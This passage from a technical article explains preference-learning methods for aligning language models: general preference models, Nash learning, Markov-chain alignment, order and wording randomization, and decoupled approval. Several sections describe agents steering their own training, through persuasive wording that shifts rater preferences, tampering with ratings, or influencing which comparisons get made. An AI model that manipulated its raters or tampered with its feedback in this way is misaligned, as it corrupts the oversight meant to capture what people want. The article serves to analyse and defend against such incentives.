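Swapping the responses reverses the sign, a property called skew-symmetry, so the order in which the model receives them can't affect its prediction. If every response has $b = 1$, the formula becomes $a_i - a_j$, which is the Bradley–Terry model.

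Each response's two numbers also define an arrow on a flat surface. The formula then equals the product of the two arrows' lengths and the sine of the angle from one to the other. Three arrows about 0.89 long and 120 degrees apart give each response log-odds of log 2 over the next, which reproduces the cycle in which each response beats the next two-thirds of the time.

A model that reads both responses together can represent cycles too, but its output usually still depends on which response comes first, even when developers shuffle the order during training. It also needs 4,950 comparisons to cover every pair among 100 responses, whereas the General Preference Model processes each response once.

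Zhang and colleagues' model predicted every choice correctly on datasets they built from cyclic preferences, while a Bradley–Terry model got 50% to 63% right. Some gap was inevitable because Bradley–Terry scores can't form a cycle. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, their model beat Bradley–Terry by 7.4 points at 2 billion parameters and by 1.3 points at 8 billion. Those gains may come from the model's extra flexibility, since RewardBench wasn't designed around cycles.

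Training a language model with the General Preference Model had mixed results. In one comparison, the smaller version gave a 45.6% win rate against GPT-4-Turbo, compared with 42.1% for Bradley–Terry. But the responses were also longer, and after correcting for length, the win rate was 36.1%, compared with 40.0% for Bradley–Terry.

A cycle can also leave no room for a clear winner. With two numbers per response, the arrows in a cycle point all the way round the circle, but a response that beats all of them would need them all to lie within the same half-turn. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that longer lists solve this for some cycles, but that any fixed length fails for others. Their hybrid model adds an ordinary score:

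$$s(i \text{ over } j) = (r_i - r_j) + (a_i b_j - a_j b_i)$$

A response with a high enough $r$ can now beat everything in the cycle. On RewardBench 2, the hybrid outscored the best alternative by 1.2 points with the smaller model and by 0.9 points with the larger one.

The second part of the formula measures how cyclic people's preferences are only if the arrows average to zero across responses. In one trained model they averaged about (0.13, −0.51), so the second part also contained some of the overall ranking of responses.

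These models can make it easier to represent preferences across options accurately, but they also learn any framing effects in the data. They don't determine which response a system should give when every response loses to some other response.

### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, answer that question with a game. Two policies each produce a response, and each tries to produce the one that a preference model favours. The aim is to find a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time:

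$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \text{ over } \pi')$$

When both players use such a policy, neither can do better by changing alone, which makes it a Nash equilibrium.

For the two-thirds cycle, suppose a policy gives A, B and C with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$. An opponent who always gives the same response wins with these probabilities:

- Always A: $1/2 + (b - c)/6$
- Always B: $1/2 + (c - a)/6$
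- Always C: $1/2 + (a - b)/6$

Each response's win rate against the policy is 1/2 plus a fraction, and the three fractions sum to zero. Unless they are all zero, one is positive, and that response beats the policy more than half the time. They are all zero only if the policy gives each response a third of the time. For example, a policy that always gave A would lose to C two-thirds of the time.

This calculation does not require transitivity. In their work on majority cycles, Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, the equilibrium is a single response exactly when a majority prefers it to each of the others. Nash learning would therefore always give A in the earlier example, where 60% chose A over B, 60% chose A over C and 88% chose B over C, whereas the Bradley–Terry model ranked B first. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) gives conditions under which other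 payoffs preserve this behaviour, and log-odds satisfy them.

Munos and colleagues also argue that the equilibrium is less sensitive to small changes in the population. Suppose Condorcet's three groups make up 34%, 33% and 33% of raters. The best-fitting reward model scores A slightly higher than B and C, so a policy trained with no penalty for moving from its starting point always gives A. If the extra percentage point belonged to the second group instead, that policy would always give B. The Nash policy stays close to an even split, giving A, B and C 34%, 32% and 34% of the time in the first case.

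An even split still gives everyone their least favourite response a third of the time. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, consider the Nash learning objective too pessimistic because it prepares for an adversary that ordinary use doesn't involve. They instead make each new response depend on the previous one. With the two-thirds cycle, a user who keeps asking reaches their favourite in two attempts on average, compared with three under Nash learning. A system that never repeated a response would also average two attempts.

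They show that Nash learning, their own method and ordinary RLHF produce nearly the same policy when the log-odds around every triangle sum to almost zero. The practical case for Nash learning therefore depends on how large real cycles are. Xing's analysis of Chatbot Arena votes suggests they may be small, at least in comparisons between whole language models.

The experimental evidence is limited. On a summarization task, an AI judge preferred one version of Nash learning to an RLHF model about 60% of the time, but Munos and colleagues caution that the two approaches relied on different learned models and that the test wasn't meant to show which is better. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) finds a possible stability problem in the simplest form of training, where a policy plays against itself, and adds a correction.

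### What Nash learning still takes for granted

Munos and colleagues point out that a pairwise preference model depends less than a reward model on which pairs raters see. With enough data, it learns a separate percentage for each pair, so showing raters A and C half as often as the other pairs changes nothing, whereas it made a Bradley–Terry model rank A first. But if nobody compares A with C, the model's percentage for that pair is a guess. This can happen when a policy stops producing a response, because the policy then also stops generating comparisons that involve that response.

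An agent that can choose the wording remains a more serious problem. Nash learning doesn't require transitive preferences, but its game treats the preference probabilities as fixed payoffs, so they must not depend on the agent. Suppose an agent facing the two-thirds cycle finds a wording that raises the share choosing A over C from 33% to 52%, a slightly smaller shift than the average framing effect in the disease problem. A now beats both alternatives, and the equilibrium changes from an even split to A every time.

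### Collecting the data differently

Some safeguards act before any model sees the answers. The easiest is to randomize which response comes first. This requires no extra judgments, while showing every pair in both orders doubles the number needed.

Randomizing the order of the responses stops position from favouring either one on average, but it can make real differences look smaller. Suppose the log-odds of choosing A would be 1 without position bias, and that coming first adds 2 while coming second subtracts 2. A then wins 95% of comparisons when it comes first and 27% when it comes second. The average is 61%, which corresponds to log-odds of only 0.45. A developer who records the order can average the two log-odds instead, which gives (3 − 1)/2 = 1.

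Repeating some comparisons with the same rater shows how much of the inconsistency is noise. If raters reverse 20% of their answers, it takes about 1,600 repeats to estimate that rate to within two percentage points. The repeats must be far enough apart that the rater forgets the first answer. To check for cycles, developers also have to pay for the third comparison in each set of three options. These checks only measure incoherence, so developers still have to decide how to handle it.

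Developers can measure framing effects by randomly varying how a question is worded. They need roughly 1,600 answers to each of two wordings for an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference, but only about 80 to each for a 22-point difference. A learner that uses the results is protected against steering by wording, but only for wordings developers have tested. To keep this protection, developers would have to restrict the agent to an approved list of questions, which would make conversations less flexible. They would still need to judge which wording best reveals what people want.

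Separating the action an agent takes from the action it asks a person to rate can remove some incentives to tamper. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that draws two actions independently from its policy. The agent carries out one and asks a person to rate the other, and training uses only the rating.

For example, suppose an honest action deserves a rating of 1 and a tampering action deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next rating. Ordinary training would credit tampering with 10 and honesty with 1. If the agent instead asks for a rating of one action while independently tampering half the time, both ratings rise by 5 on average. Honesty gets 6 and tampering gets 5, so training favours honesty.

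In a simulated 3D environment, standard agents learned to tamper, while agents trained this way avoided tampering and still performed the task well. The proof assumes that tampering changes every rating by the same amount. If tampering instead added 10 only to its own rating, it would average 5 and the honest action would stay at 1. Persuasive wording is more like this case, since it makes a particular option look better.

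The method also still lets the agent's policy determine which actions people rate. To make pairs fully independent of the agent, developers could take responses from a fixed collection and compare every pair equally often. If raters have the two-thirds cycle, equal sampling gives all three responses the same score, so nobody can choose the winner by leaving out a pair. However, the number of pairs grows quickly, from 45 for ten responses to 4,950 for 100. Many of the labels would also concern responses that the current model rarely gives, leaving less data about the ones it does give.

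### Coherent preferences or protected learning?

Fixing the pairs and wordings in advance brings a system closer to uninfluenceable learning, which counterfactual learning aims for directly. But protecting the learning process doesn't make anyone's preferences coherent. A frozen Bradley–Terry model is safe from steering, but it is still wrong if it ranks B above A against the wishes of the majority. Nash learning would correctly choose A from accurate percentages, but the process can be riggable if the agent's questions change those percentages.

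Improving the data during deployment can also weaken the protection. Developers who replace a biased question wording may get better answers, but if the agent's behaviour affected their decision, the agent has influenced its own goal. This is one reason Armstrong and colleagues want so much settled before learning starts. A compromise would be to fix the rule for revising questions in advance and apply it only to randomized tests in which the agent plays no part. Developers would then be less free to respond to problems the rule didn't anticipate.

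In the last two columns of the table, "open" means that an agent could still steer the result by that route.

| Repair | Across options | Across descriptions | Over time | Choosing pairs | Choosing wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deconflicted Graph Rewards | Removes cycles | No effect | No effect | Open, through the responses the agent writes | Open |
| ELSPR | Reduces cycles | Treats order-dependent choices as ties | No effect | Open | Open |
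| General Preference Model and hybrid | Represent cycles | Remove order effects from the model but not from the data | No effect | Closed only if every pair appears often enough | Open |
| Nash learning | Needs no transitivity | No effect | No effect | Depends on its preference model | Open |
| Balanced order | No effect | Cancels or measures order effects | No effect | Open | Open, except for order |
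| Repeated items | Help to separate cycles from noise | Help to separate framing effects from noise | No effect | Open | Open |
| Varied wordings | No effect | Measure framing effects | Help the learner to predict answers | Open | Closed for tested wordings, if the learner uses the results |
| Pairs independent of the agent | No effect | No effect | No effect | Closed | Open |
| Uninfluenceable learning | No effect | No effect | Keeps the expected goal the same whatever the agent does, if its beliefs are coherent | Closed | Closed |
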